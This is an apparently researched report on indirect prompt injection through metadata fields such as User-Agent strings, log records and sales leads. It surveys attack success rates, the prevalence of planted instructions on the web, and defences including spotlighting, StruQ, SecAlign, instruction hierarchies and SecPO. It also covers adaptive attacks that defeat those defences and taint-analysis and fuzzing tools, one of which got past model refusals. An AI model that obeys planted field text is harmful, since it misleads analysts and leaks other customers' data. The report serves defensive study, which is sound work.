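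Models released close together can also differ in how well they resist these attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attacks, so about one in 35 succeeded. Successors to both models followed on 17 November, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic's models show a similar trend. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that, in the browser test without added safeguards, Opus 4.6 failed in 119 of 148 cases and Claude Mythos Preview failed in one. Anthropic calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection.

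The number of attempts matters a lot for metadata fields because an anonymous visitor can easily send thousands of web requests. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, as Astra's internal score might suggest, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again, and an agent may read only a few of the entries. Repetition still helps attackers, though. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical environment succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

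OpenAI's overall figures don't give separate rates for filenames, user agents or form entries. The security company Reco tested a newer model, Claude Fable 5, by planting a false internal note in a sales lead and giving the record to an Agentforce agent running the model. The agent had instructions to treat record fields as data and never follow commands in them, but it still looked up another company's deals, which had nothing to do with the user's request. This single published failure doesn't establish a rate, and Reco has security products to sell, but it shows that a recent model can still fail as earlier ones did in ForcedLeak.

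### From a test result to real harm

All of these tests give the model the hostile text and mainly measure whether it obeys. Outside the laboratory, a successful attack also requires that someone plant the text, that an agent with access to something worth misusing read it, and that no one stop the agent from acting on it. *LogJack* intercepted the dangerous commands, so it can't show how many would have worked on a company's real systems. Pandey and Bhujang did not study whether a human analyst would have believed the misleading summaries.

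Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can also understate how often attacks succeed, because a determined attacker can adapt to the target, as Noma's researchers did with Grafana's assistant. A company therefore can't estimate its losses by multiplying a published success rate by the number of entries in its logs. It would also need to know how many of those entries are hostile, and there is hardly any public data on that.

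### Instructions found on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) measured how common such text is on public websites. The team searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. The researchers then reviewed the matches to remove harmless ones, such as articles about prompt injection.

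The study confirmed 12,075 instances of such text on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages in every million. This is a minimum, since the search could find only phrases on its list. The text also tends to last, as 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained instructions then. The study also cites a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious instructions in Common Crawl between November 2025 and February 2026.

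To study what the instructions were for, the researchers added examples from two search services for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. They had searched specifically for these examples, so the total doesn't measure how common such text is. About half of the instances (7,887) were in HTTP response headers, mostly in invented fields with names such as "X-AI". Another 213 were in meta tags and 8 in page titles. The researchers counted every header match as genuine without reviewing it individually, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there.

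A site's owner controls its response headers and usually its meta tags. The server sends response headers to the visitor, whereas the visitor sends the User-Agent header to the server. Instructions in a response header can therefore reach a visitor's crawler or browser agent, but they wouldn't normally appear in the access log that a company's own assistant reads. The study doesn't show how many visitors put instructions in their user agents. Finding out would require searching server logs, which companies rarely publish, but a large cloud provider or firewall company could search its own records.

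Of the 12,075 Common Crawl instances, 220 (1.8%) were text that users posted in comments and forums, the closest match to a stranger writing on someone else's system. Site owners wrote about 81%, and most of the rest came from contributors such as people posting job advertisements.

The researchers inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording, and some instructions had more than one:

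| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal details or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Much of this text seems to come from website owners who don't want AI systems to copy their pages. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is a request for random numbers. Only a tiny share, 13 instances, are attempts to steal data, but an attacker targeting one company would have little reason to put the text on a public page where a crawler could find it.

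Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed the instructions that site owners had written. They took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models followed them most often, in 4.2% of trials, compared with 0.6% for closed commercial models. These rates are far below the 88% in Silent Egress, where researchers wrote the text to work against one small model that had a secret to send.

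Models also followed the instructions more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9% of trials) than as HTML code (1.1%). HTML can show that a passage is hidden or is only a comment, and plain text removes these clues. The rate was 0.2% in the raw format, the only one that included the response headers, but about a quarter of those trials ended in errors because the input was too long for some models. A log line is short enough to avoid that problem, so the low rate for raw pages is weak evidence that headers in logs are safe.

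## Can filters or marks in the prompt keep field text from acting as instructions?

Developers can remove a field's text before it reaches the model, use a filter to check it for instructions, or mark it as untrusted. Removing the text is the most dependable option, because a model can't follow instructions it never receives, but the model also loses the information in that text. Filters and marks keep the text and lower the chance that the model follows instructions in it. That chance can be small in tests with a fixed set of attacks, but for most of these defences it has risen sharply when evaluators adapted their attacks.

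### Why English can't be escaped

As David C points out, escaping relies on a grammar that English lacks. In HTML, the character `<` can begin a tag, so software replaces it in a visitor's text with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a "less than" sign. In SQL, a single quotation mark ends a piece of text, so software doubles any that belong to the text itself. In both cases, the reader sees the original text, but it can no longer act as code.

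"Check the firewall settings" contains no special characters for a filter to remove. It could be an order, a quotation or a line from a manual, depending on who wrote it and why. If software garbled the sentence enough to make it unreadable as an order, the model couldn't use its meaning either.

The boundaries between messages in a prompt do have a grammar, because chat software marks them with reserved tokens. A program can remove these tokens from a visitor's text so that the text can't end one message and start another. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) includes this step in its defence. Removing the tokens protects the real boundaries, but the model can still act on ordinary words within a message.

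Early telephone networks had the same problem. They sent control tones along the same line as callers' voices, and some people made free calls by imitating the tones. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate network. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) suggest that language models need a similar separate channel, but they see no straightforward way to build one into current models.

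### Sending the model less text

Developers can often avoid the problem by not sending a stranger's words at all. In the log record of the old Netscape browser, the status code should be a three-digit number and the network address should have a standard form, so a program can reject anything else. It can also compare the User-Agent string with a list of known browsers and send only the matching name:

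`remote_ip=127.0.0.1 status=200 browser=Netscape 4`

If the browser string matches nothing on the list, the program sends "unrecognised". A visitor can still lie about the browser, but only by choosing a value from the list, so they can't add a sentence. The full string stays in the log for people to read.

Losing the original string matters little if the assistant is counting visitors or explaining a server error, but it matters more in security work, where an odd User-Agent string may be the only sign of a scanning tool. The label "unrecognised" could mean either an attack or a new phone.

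Dropping a field is simpler still. An assistant that explains server errors, for example, seldom needs the referrer. A template that lists the fields to include is safer than one that lists the fields to leave out, because a new field then stays out of the prompt until someone adds it. By default, LlamaIndex includes every metadata field that the developer hasn't excluded.

Truncation is weaker, since a sentence was enough to carry an attack in SpiderLabs' tests and a title was enough in the Cline case. Some fields, such as error messages and customer enquiries, are useful only as free text, so developers need a defence that keeps the words.

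### Filters that look for instructions

A filter reads the text and decides whether it contains a planted instruction. The commercial filters Shah tested missed nearly all the commands planted in cloud logs. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern-matching rules of prompt-shield, an open-source filter he develops, on 8,276 attacks from three outside collections. The rules caught 64% of the attacks in the first collection, 55% in the second and 85% in the third. They caught about 92% of the attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler attacks without the usual keywords. Planted log text that resembles routine maintenance advice probably belongs with the subtler attacks.

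A more sensitive filter raises more false alarms. When Munirathinam added a detector that compares text with known attacks, the filter flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, up from 0.9%. If that rate held for logs, the filter would raise 38,000 false alarms a day on a server that records a million harmless lines daily.

The same detector caught 19 of 20 attacks in an initial test and none after Munirathinam adapted them to evade it. In a separate test, he adapted 20 attacks to evade another detector, and the full set of detectors caught all of them. This is some evidence for combining filters, but he had not adapted those attacks to evade the full set.

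### Marking the text as untrusted

Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, call their approach spotlighting. Software changes how the untrusted text looks, and the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to take instructions from text marked this way. They tested three kinds of mark, which would change the Netscape string as follows:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
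| Delimiting: symbols at each end | `<<Mozilla/4.08 [en] (Win98; I ;Nav)>>` |
| Datamarking: a symbol in place of every space | `Mozilla/4.08^[en]^(Win98;^I^;Nav)` |
| Encoding: the text rewritten in base64, a standard code | `TW96aWxsYS80LjA4IFtlbl0gKFdpbjk4OyBJIDtOYXYp` |

In one experiment, 1,000 documents each contained an instruction to reply with one particular word. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning in the system prompt had almost no effect on its own. Adding delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, which had been about 60%. In a summarising task, datamarking cut the success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

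Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding greatly lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made decoding mistakes, but had little effect on most of GPT-4's scores. Hines and colleagues warn that datamarking may not suit some kinds of text, such as computer code. Log lines may have the same problem, since their spaces and symbols can carry meaning.

An attack counted as successful only if the requested word replaced the model's whole answer. An otherwise normal summary that gave a false network address, as in SpiderLabs' tests, would not have counted. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that spotlighting would keep a log summary accurate.

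In 2024, Hines and colleagues advised against plain delimiters because an attacker who learned the symbols could include them in the text. They proposed choosing new marks at random for each request. An attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing k characters picked at random from a set of N, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. This makes the marks hard to forge, but the model can still follow an instruction in the marked text.

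*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's test of a version of spotlighting on emails. Software inserted a marker every eight characters in the body and in two metadata fields, the sender and subject. The researchers found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text, which suggests that the markers helped more by making an instruction harder for Gemini to recognise than by identifying where the text came from.

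More recent work has tried to improve the marks. *LTBD* (2026) trains the delimiters themselves and leaves the model unchanged, while *Semantic Overlays* (2026) attaches annotations outside the text's tokens. Plain delimiting is still used as a baseline. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version with one pair of marks around each tool response. If an agent searched a server log with this version, the same pair would enclose both the address the server observed and the string the visitor wrote. According to *PARSE* (2026), delimiters help little when planted text resembles the document around it.

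### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Spotlighting relies on a model that never learned what the marks mean, whereas StruQ trains the model to use them. In the log example, the developer's request to explain the entry goes in an instruction section and the whole record goes in a data section, with reserved tokens between them. Half of the training examples are ordinary, and most of the rest have an extra instruction in the data section that the model is trained to ignore.

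Training minimises −log p(y_w | x), where x is the whole input and y_w is the desired response, here an explanation of the Netscape visit. Training cut the success rate of every handwritten attack tested on two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, to 2% or less. Automated attacks that searched for effective wording succeeded more often, and the strongest still worked 58% of the time against Llama, compared with 97% before training. On a general test of answer quality, Llama's score did not fall and Mistral's fell by about one percentage point.

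Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, identified a weakness in StruQ's training. A model with V possible tokens can produce Vᴸ different responses of length L, so making one good response more likely does little to make a particular bad one less likely. SecAlign therefore also gives the model an unwanted response, y_l, which obeys the planted text. It minimises:

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)])

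Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model being trained stays to the original. The result gets smaller as the model learns to prefer the wanted response more strongly than the original did. The strongest automated attacks succeeded 1% of the time on one model and 8% on another, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ. The researchers found no loss of answer quality.

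This was too optimistic for agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks for agents that use tools. With no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever came last, including real requests from users.

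The researchers mostly solved this by placing planted instructions at the beginning of the data in about half of the training examples. They also had the original model write the training responses. The new version completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the untrained model, but other models completed slightly fewer after this training. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded 1.9% of the time against the new version, down from 14.7% for the untrained model.

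The training also made the model better at rephrasing commands without carrying them out, raising its success rate from 19.8% to 78.9%. This matters for a log assistant, which may need to report an instruction in a visitor's header without following it.

### Ranking messages by role

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy also relies on training, but it uses several levels of trust. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's system message above the user's message, and both above tool results. In the log example, the developer tells the model to explain entries, an engineer asks about one, and the record arrives as a tool result. The model should ignore any instruction in the record's User-Agent string.

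Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if it had never seen such instructions. Its resistance to attacks improved by up to 63% on their main tests, and also improved for types of attack left out of the training. In two tests, the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests designed to resemble attacks. The researchers expected that powerful attacks would still work.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule about acceptable responses. Start with every possible response and take the messages from highest to lowest rank. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that would satisfy the next message, then:

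Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if they have any response in common; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. This rule works well when the planted text conflicts with the developer's instructions. But a request to add a harmless-looking note to a summary may not conflict with anything, and a false statement is not an instruction. Wallace and colleagues' stricter assumption, that the model should ignore every instruction in a tool result, would cover the request but not the false statement.

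The ranking also depends on the software giving each message the right role. The template that Pandey and Bhujang tested put log records in the user's message, which would give a visitor's string the same rank as the engineer's question. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labelling is a security requirement because models learn to give more weight to text with a privileged label. Adding levels, as in the five-level scheme of *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), would not correct a wrong label.

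Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on new conflicts between messages, using another model to find attacks that worked against it during training. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on OpenAI's internal set of planted instructions rose from 44% to 100%. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

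Results for this kind of training vary greatly between tests. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI trained with the instruction hierarchy, obeyed the planted text in 1% of cases in a simple test in *SecAlign*. It did so in 76% of cases in a test from *PIArena* (2026), cited in *Semantic Overlays*, that used retrieved documents. The tasks and measures differed, but the gap supports *PIArena*'s finding that defences that do well on one benchmark often fail on others.

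### When evaluators adapted their attacks

Most of the low rates so far come from attacks that researchers prepared without studying the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They used automated searches, models trained to attack and a contest with more than 500 people.

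AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but after the researchers adapted the attacks, they succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta-SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tested. Adapted attacks also got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues seem to have tested spotlighting only with plain delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so the result doesn't show how well random datamarking or encoding would have done. The test also favored attackers by allowing them many attempts with feedback. An anonymous visitor usually can't see the output of a company's log assistant, but can often practice on their own copy of the same product, as Tenable did with its mock victim.

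A year later, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried to fix the weakness in Meta-SecAlign. They noticed that its training formula kept the new model close to the original even when the input contained an attack, which is when the original is unsafe. SecPO instead compares the new model's response with the original's response to the same input without the planted text. During training, it also makes up to 240 attempts per example to find a strong attack.

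The researchers tested the result on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. For the adapted attacks, they used 80 AgentDojo cases and allowed 800 attempts at each:

| Training | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Cases in which an adapted attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% | 90.7% |

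Meta-SecAlign blocked most of the fixed attacks but hardly any of the adapted ones, so a developer who ran only the fixed test would have badly overestimated its protection. SecPO greatly reduced the success of both kinds of attack without reducing the number of tasks completed. It also helped when the planted text was close to the user's own task. In 481 such cases from another benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. That result is encouraging for cases like Agentjacking.

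Still, attacks succeeded in about 7 of the 80 cases. Attackers may also find better methods, as they did after Meta-SecAlign. SecPO relies on the software to identify untrusted text, which it may not be able to do when an employee has added notes to a visitor's entry in a customer record.

### What a lower success rate is worth

Defenders don't generally claim that these methods are enough on their own. Wallace and colleagues recommend other safeguards, such as asking users to approve some actions. Even Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one limited part of a defence.

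Guo and colleagues got some idea of the benefit by paying 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, with bonuses for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% after training. Having the model also review its own responses reduced this to 7.1%. With training alone, the chance of success on each attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, so an attacker would need very roughly 250 attempts instead of 67.

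That is a modest obstacle for someone who can send 250 web requests in a few seconds, if the agent reads them all. It is a much greater obstacle if an employee has to open a new sales lead for each attempt, because the attempts could then take months and would leave many suspicious records. The value of a lower rate also depends on what the agent has permission to do.

Combining defences may help less than their separate results suggest. If two independent defences each let through 10% of attacks, together they would let through 1%. But the same text can get past both, and Nasr and colleagues got past models and filters even when they were combined. Guo and colleagues found that some extra safeguards made their newly trained model less capable, and a few made it less resistant to attacks.

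A mark in the prompt is still part of the input from which the model calculates its next token. Training can make the model very unlikely to obey instructions in marked text in the cases that researchers try, but successful tests can't rule out that an untried wording would work. A parameterised query gives a firmer guarantee because the database never parses the value as a command. A program that replaces a User-Agent string with a browser name from a fixed list works similarly. It can contain bugs, but a developer can find them by reading the code, and if the code is correct, no wording can get a sentence through. Software outside the model can also enforce rules on tool calls, but it needs its own record of which text is untrusted.

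## What does taint analysis do in ordinary programs, and can it find where fields enter prompts?

Software can restrict what untrusted text does only if it can identify that text. In ordinary programs, developers often use taint analysis for this. It marks data from outside the program as "tainted" and follows it to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. Several tools now apply the method to the code around language models. They have found real flaws, mostly in programs that run a model's output as a command. They are much worse at tracing a field that passes through a database or another company's service on its way to the prompt.

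### A photo's date and a system command

A flaw in ExifTool, a popular program for reading image tags, illustrates all the parts of the method. In February 2026 the security company Kaspersky found that a crafted photo could make ExifTool run commands on a Mac. The flaw, CVE-2026-3102, affected version 13.49 and earlier, but only when the user ran the program with a certain optional setting. ExifTool's developers fixed it the same month.

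The "source" is where untrusted data enters a program. Here it was the photo's date field, which anyone with the file can edit. The "sink" is an operation where the data could do harm, in this case a call that hands a line of text to the operating system to run as a command. Between the two, taint "propagates" whenever the program copies the data, joins it to other text or passes it to another function. ExifTool copied the date into a variable and joined it to a filename and some fixed text to build the command.

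A "sanitiser" is a step in between that makes the data safe. On this path, ExifTool sanitised the filename but not the date, so text in the date could become part of the command. Kaspersky's researcher found the gap by tracing each piece of the command back from the dangerous call. Automated tools often work backwards too.

Version 13.50 gives the operating system the name of the program to run, with the date and the filename as separate arguments, instead of building a line of text. The operating system doesn't look for commands inside an argument, so the date needs no escaping. Kaspersky considers this the most reliable fix for this type of flaw, and it works for the same reason as a parameterised query.

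After the repair, the tainted date still reaches the call, but in a position where it can't become a command. A prompt has no such position, because the service joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens. This happens even though model APIs accept separate messages with roles, in a list much like ExifTool's list of arguments. If the prompt is the sink, the only dependable sanitisers are leaving out the outsider's text or replacing it with a value from a fixed list.

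### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning set out the theory behind such tracking in a 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. In her model, each piece of data has a label, the labels are ordered, and information may move only to a place with an equal or higher label. Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy, so the order ran from public to secret. For taint it runs from trusted to untrusted, so trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not enter a place reserved for trusted data.

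When a program combines two values, the result takes the lowest label that is at least as high as both. With the symbol ⊔ for this combination, the rule for two labels is:

trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

A lattice is a set of ordered labels in which any two labels have a combination like this, and also a highest label that is at or below both. It can have more than two labels, such as one for each group of people who might have written a value.

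A program can label the network address in the old Netscape browser's log record as trusted and the browser string as untrusted while it keeps the two fields separate. Once a template joins them into one line, the whole line is untrusted, and so is any prompt that contains it.

Perl has had a practical form of taint analysis, with two labels, since about 1990. In its taint mode, command-line arguments, all file input and the names in a directory listing start out tainted. The program stops with an error if tainted data reaches a system command. A programmer can clear the taint by matching the text against a pattern and using only the part that matched, but Perl doesn't check whether the pattern is strict enough. ExifTool is a Perl program, but taint mode is optional and most scripts run without it.

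### Running the program or reading its code

Perl's taint mode is a form of dynamic analysis, which follows data while a program runs. TaintDroid, a research system from 2010, tracked private data on Android phones this way, such as the user's location. Its creators tested 30 popular apps and found possible misuse of private information in 20. TaintDroid also labeled files and messages between apps, so a value kept its label when an app saved it and read it back. Dynamic analysis slows the program down and can report only on code that runs.

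Static analysis examines the code without running it, so it can consider paths that no test has tried. FlowDroid, released in 2014, is a widely used static tool for Android apps. Such tools have to approximate. They may report a path that can never occur, which is a false alarm, or lose a real one, which is a miss, perhaps because the program chooses which function to call only as it runs. Researchers usually summarise the two kinds of error like this:

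precision = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws reported

recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws

Static tools also tend to miss implicit flows, in which a value only affects a decision. In an explicit flow, the program copies the value or computes something from it. For example, a program might set `old_browser` to true if the visitor's string contains "Netscape". This flow is implicit because the programmer wrote the word "true", and the visitor's string only determines whether the program uses it. Following every implicit flow would taint a large part of most programs, so many tools ignore them.

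Ignoring implicit flows is often reasonable for prompts. A program that replaces a browser string with a name from a fixed list turns an explicit flow into an implicit one. The string then affects only which name enters the prompt, so it can't carry a sentence into it.

*Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) measured FlowDroid's errors on DroidBench, a set of 190 test cases with known answers. With its default settings, FlowDroid had a precision of 0.83 but a recall of 0.42. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0 for implicit flows and 0.17 for data that moves between separate components of an app.

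They also had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, explore the same code and trace the flows itself. Its precision was 0.96 and its recall 0.95. DroidBench has been public for years, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. On five real apps, the model reported 17 flows that FlowDroid had not, and 16 of them were genuine. It also missed several flows that FlowDroid found. Miazzo and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

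### The prompt as a sink

Developers can now scan for untrusted text in prompts with CodeQL, the static analysis engine behind GitHub's code scanning. CodeQL runs queries that each describe one dangerous pattern. GitHub added an experimental query for Python in February 2026, according to *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026). In July, *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced another for JavaScript and TypeScript, which reports user-provided text that reaches a model's system prompt.

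GitHub's manual page for this second query, *System prompt injection*, rates its precision as high and lists it in the standard set, so projects that already scan their JavaScript don't have to enable it separately. The query also covers tool descriptions.

Most of the disclosed attacks put their text somewhere else, such as in a log record or the result of a tool call. The draft JavaScript query came with a companion query that covers user-role messages. A contributor using the name BazookaMusic (2026) proposed both in June and warned that the companion could raise many false alarms, because those messages are supposed to contain users' text. The draft gives the companion a low precision rating, which keeps it out of the standard query sets, so developers would have to select it themselves.

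GitHub's full list of changes, *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026), explains that an older OpenAI interface takes a single prompt with no roles. CodeQL used to treat that prompt as a system prompt and now treats it as a user prompt. Oddly, this means the interface with the least separation between roles gets the less prominent warning.

One of GitHub's two recommended repairs has a similar weakness. Developers can check the user's text against a fixed list of permitted values, which is a proper sanitiser, or move it out of the system prompt into a message with the user's role. Moving the text gives it lower priority, which should help with models trained to favour the developer's instructions. But it also takes the text out of the query's scope, so the warning disappears even though the model still receives the same words.

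Deciding what else counts as a sanitiser is harder for prompts than for commands. The draft treats text in a user message as safe if it passes through OpenAI's guardrails library, which checks the input before the main model receives it. BazookaMusic calls this a reasonable mitigation but concedes that the checks might be misconfigured or irrelevant to a particular attack. For system prompts, the draft doesn't accept the library as a sanitiser, because its checks are not deterministic. The stricter rule is better, because adapted attacks often got past filters in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. An analyser that accepts a filter as a sanitiser doesn't report the paths that go through it, even though an attacker may still be able to use them.

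### Model output as a source

A scan can also start from the model's response. If a stranger may have influenced the prompt, the program should treat the response as untrusted too, and a tool can check whether it reaches a shell command, a database query or a web request. *TaintP2X*, a paper by He, Wang and colleagues for the ICSE software engineering conference in April 2026, presents a static tool for Python programs that works this way.

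TaintP2X starts with 236 sinks and 97 sources, which are known ways of calling a model. Many programs wrap the call in a function of their own, so the tool uses a language model to identify these functions and add them to the list of sources. It then finds the functions that a model's output can reach and the functions that can lead to a sink, and looks for complete paths through the functions in both sets. Finally, the language model discards paths where the prompt is entirely fixed text or where the program seems to clean the output properly.

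He and colleagues count any prompt with variable content as one that an attacker might influence, so they don't need to determine whether the content came from a web request or from a database row written a year ago. But this also means that a report doesn't show whether any visitor to the website could carry out the attack or only an employee.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws in a test. He et al. then used it to scan 4,772 open-source projects that contained both calls to a model and dangerous operations. The tool reported 101 paths in 75 of the projects (1.6%), and 74 of those paths ended in running code or a command. The team submitted 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven flaws and had fixed five when the paper came out. Some of the other reports may also describe real flaws.

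The language model's final review cut the share of false alarms from 64% to 32%. Static analysis alone produced 263 candidate paths, of which 168 were false alarms. After the review, 114 reports remained, of which 36 were false alarms. The number of real paths also fell by 17, from 95 to 78, but the paper counts only four that the review wrongly discarded. Some false alarms came from commands that pass their arguments separately, the safe form that ExifTool now uses.

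Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), avoided false alarms by running the programs. Their tool, AgentFuzz, uses fuzzing, which tests a program by giving it many generated inputs and observing the results. It first lists the dangerous calls in an agent's code, then uses a language model to write ordinary requests that should lead the agent towards one of them. AgentFuzz measures how close each request gets, rewrites the promising ones, and reports a flaw only when a harmless test value reaches the dangerous call.

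In a test on 20 popular open-source agents with 828 dangerous calls, AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents and raised no false alarms. When the paper appeared, 23 of the flaws had entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An older tool, LLMSmith, found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz needed about two hours of processor time per flaw.

In 14 of the 34 cases, a harmful request worked only after the researchers added text to overcome the model's refusal. Some developers had relied on the model as a sanitiser by instructing it to reject risky requests, in places where a few lines of ordinary code could have restricted the value to a number.

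Liu and colleagues also examined 83 randomly chosen calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten across all the agents, though a single case is a poor basis for an estimate. In the missed case, the agent stored the attacker's text and used it dangerously only in a later exchange. A form entry in a customer database can likewise go unused until an employee asks about it. AgentFuzz also sends all its test requests through the agent's normal user input, so it doesn't check what happens when the text arrives in a filename or a log.

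Running the program is not always practical. AgentFuzz found only seven of the flaws in He and colleagues' set of 35 known flaws, partly because it couldn't set up a working copy of many of the programs. A static scan is better suited to surveying thousands of projects, but a team can use fuzzing to test its own agent before release. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends fuzzing to flaws that involve several of an agent's tools in sequence.

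### Flaws in MCP servers

A scan of an agent's own code may miss a dangerous call that is in an MCP server. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 publicly reported flaws in 45 servers. In 43 of the flaws (81%), untrusted input reached a sensitive operation, and 27 of those allowed an attacker to run commands. Because the figures cover only reported flaws, they don't show what share of all MCP servers has one. People may also look for command injection more than for other flaws because it is well known and easy to demonstrate.

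These servers have ordinary sinks, so repairs like ExifTool's are available. Of the 41 repairs that Shi and colleagues examined, 19 switched to a safer way of performing the operation and 17 cleaned the input. Four of the 41 left the flaw exploitable. Developers took 37 days on average to repair a flaw after its disclosure, and the unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days.

For servers that nobody is likely to repair soon, Shi and colleagues added warnings to the tool descriptions and asked the model to review each call it planned. Their test attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 56.6% of the time with no defence and 0.04% with both measures. The warnings identified each tool's risky parameters, but this information seems to have contributed little, because the rate was still only 0.17% when the review step was combined with deliberately wrong warnings. With the review step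 and no warnings, it was 2.2%. Like other defences that rely on the model's judgement, this one could do much worse against attacks adapted to it.

### Operations that are dangerous only in context

All these tools need to know which operations are dangerous. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, argues that a list of operations isn't enough because the same operation can be safe in one program and unsafe in another. Suppose three of an agent's tools contain the same command. The first inserts whatever text the agent supplies, the second replaces that text with a fixed value, and the third checks it against a list of permitted values. A search for the command alone would report all three, though only the first is unsafe.

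Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, still first looks for broad types of sensitive operation. For each one, it records where the input may have come from, whether it crosses from a less trusted part of the system, and whether the code appears to check the input. It also recognises how common frameworks declare an agent's tools, so it can distinguish a value supplied by an agent from an ordinary internal one.

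In 67 agent projects, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 candidate operations in under an hour. It traced 9,821 of them (41%) back to a possible source and found a possible check on 3,075 (13%). Nobody could review all the candidates by hand, and few are likely to be flaws. Cui separately reproduced 22 behaviours and found one confirmed vulnerability and one awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had effective protection under the conditions tested. The 22 behaviours were not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate.

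Context matters even more when an agent uses a tool as its owner intended. In PipeLeak, the agent sent customer records through an email function the company had given it. A static tool could correctly report a path from the model's output to that function, but the same report would be correct for every agent that sends email, and a developer could remove the path only by removing the feature. Whether a particular email is legitimate depends on whose text led to it, which can't be determined from the code alone. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES therefore track labels while the agent runs.

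### Fields that have been stored

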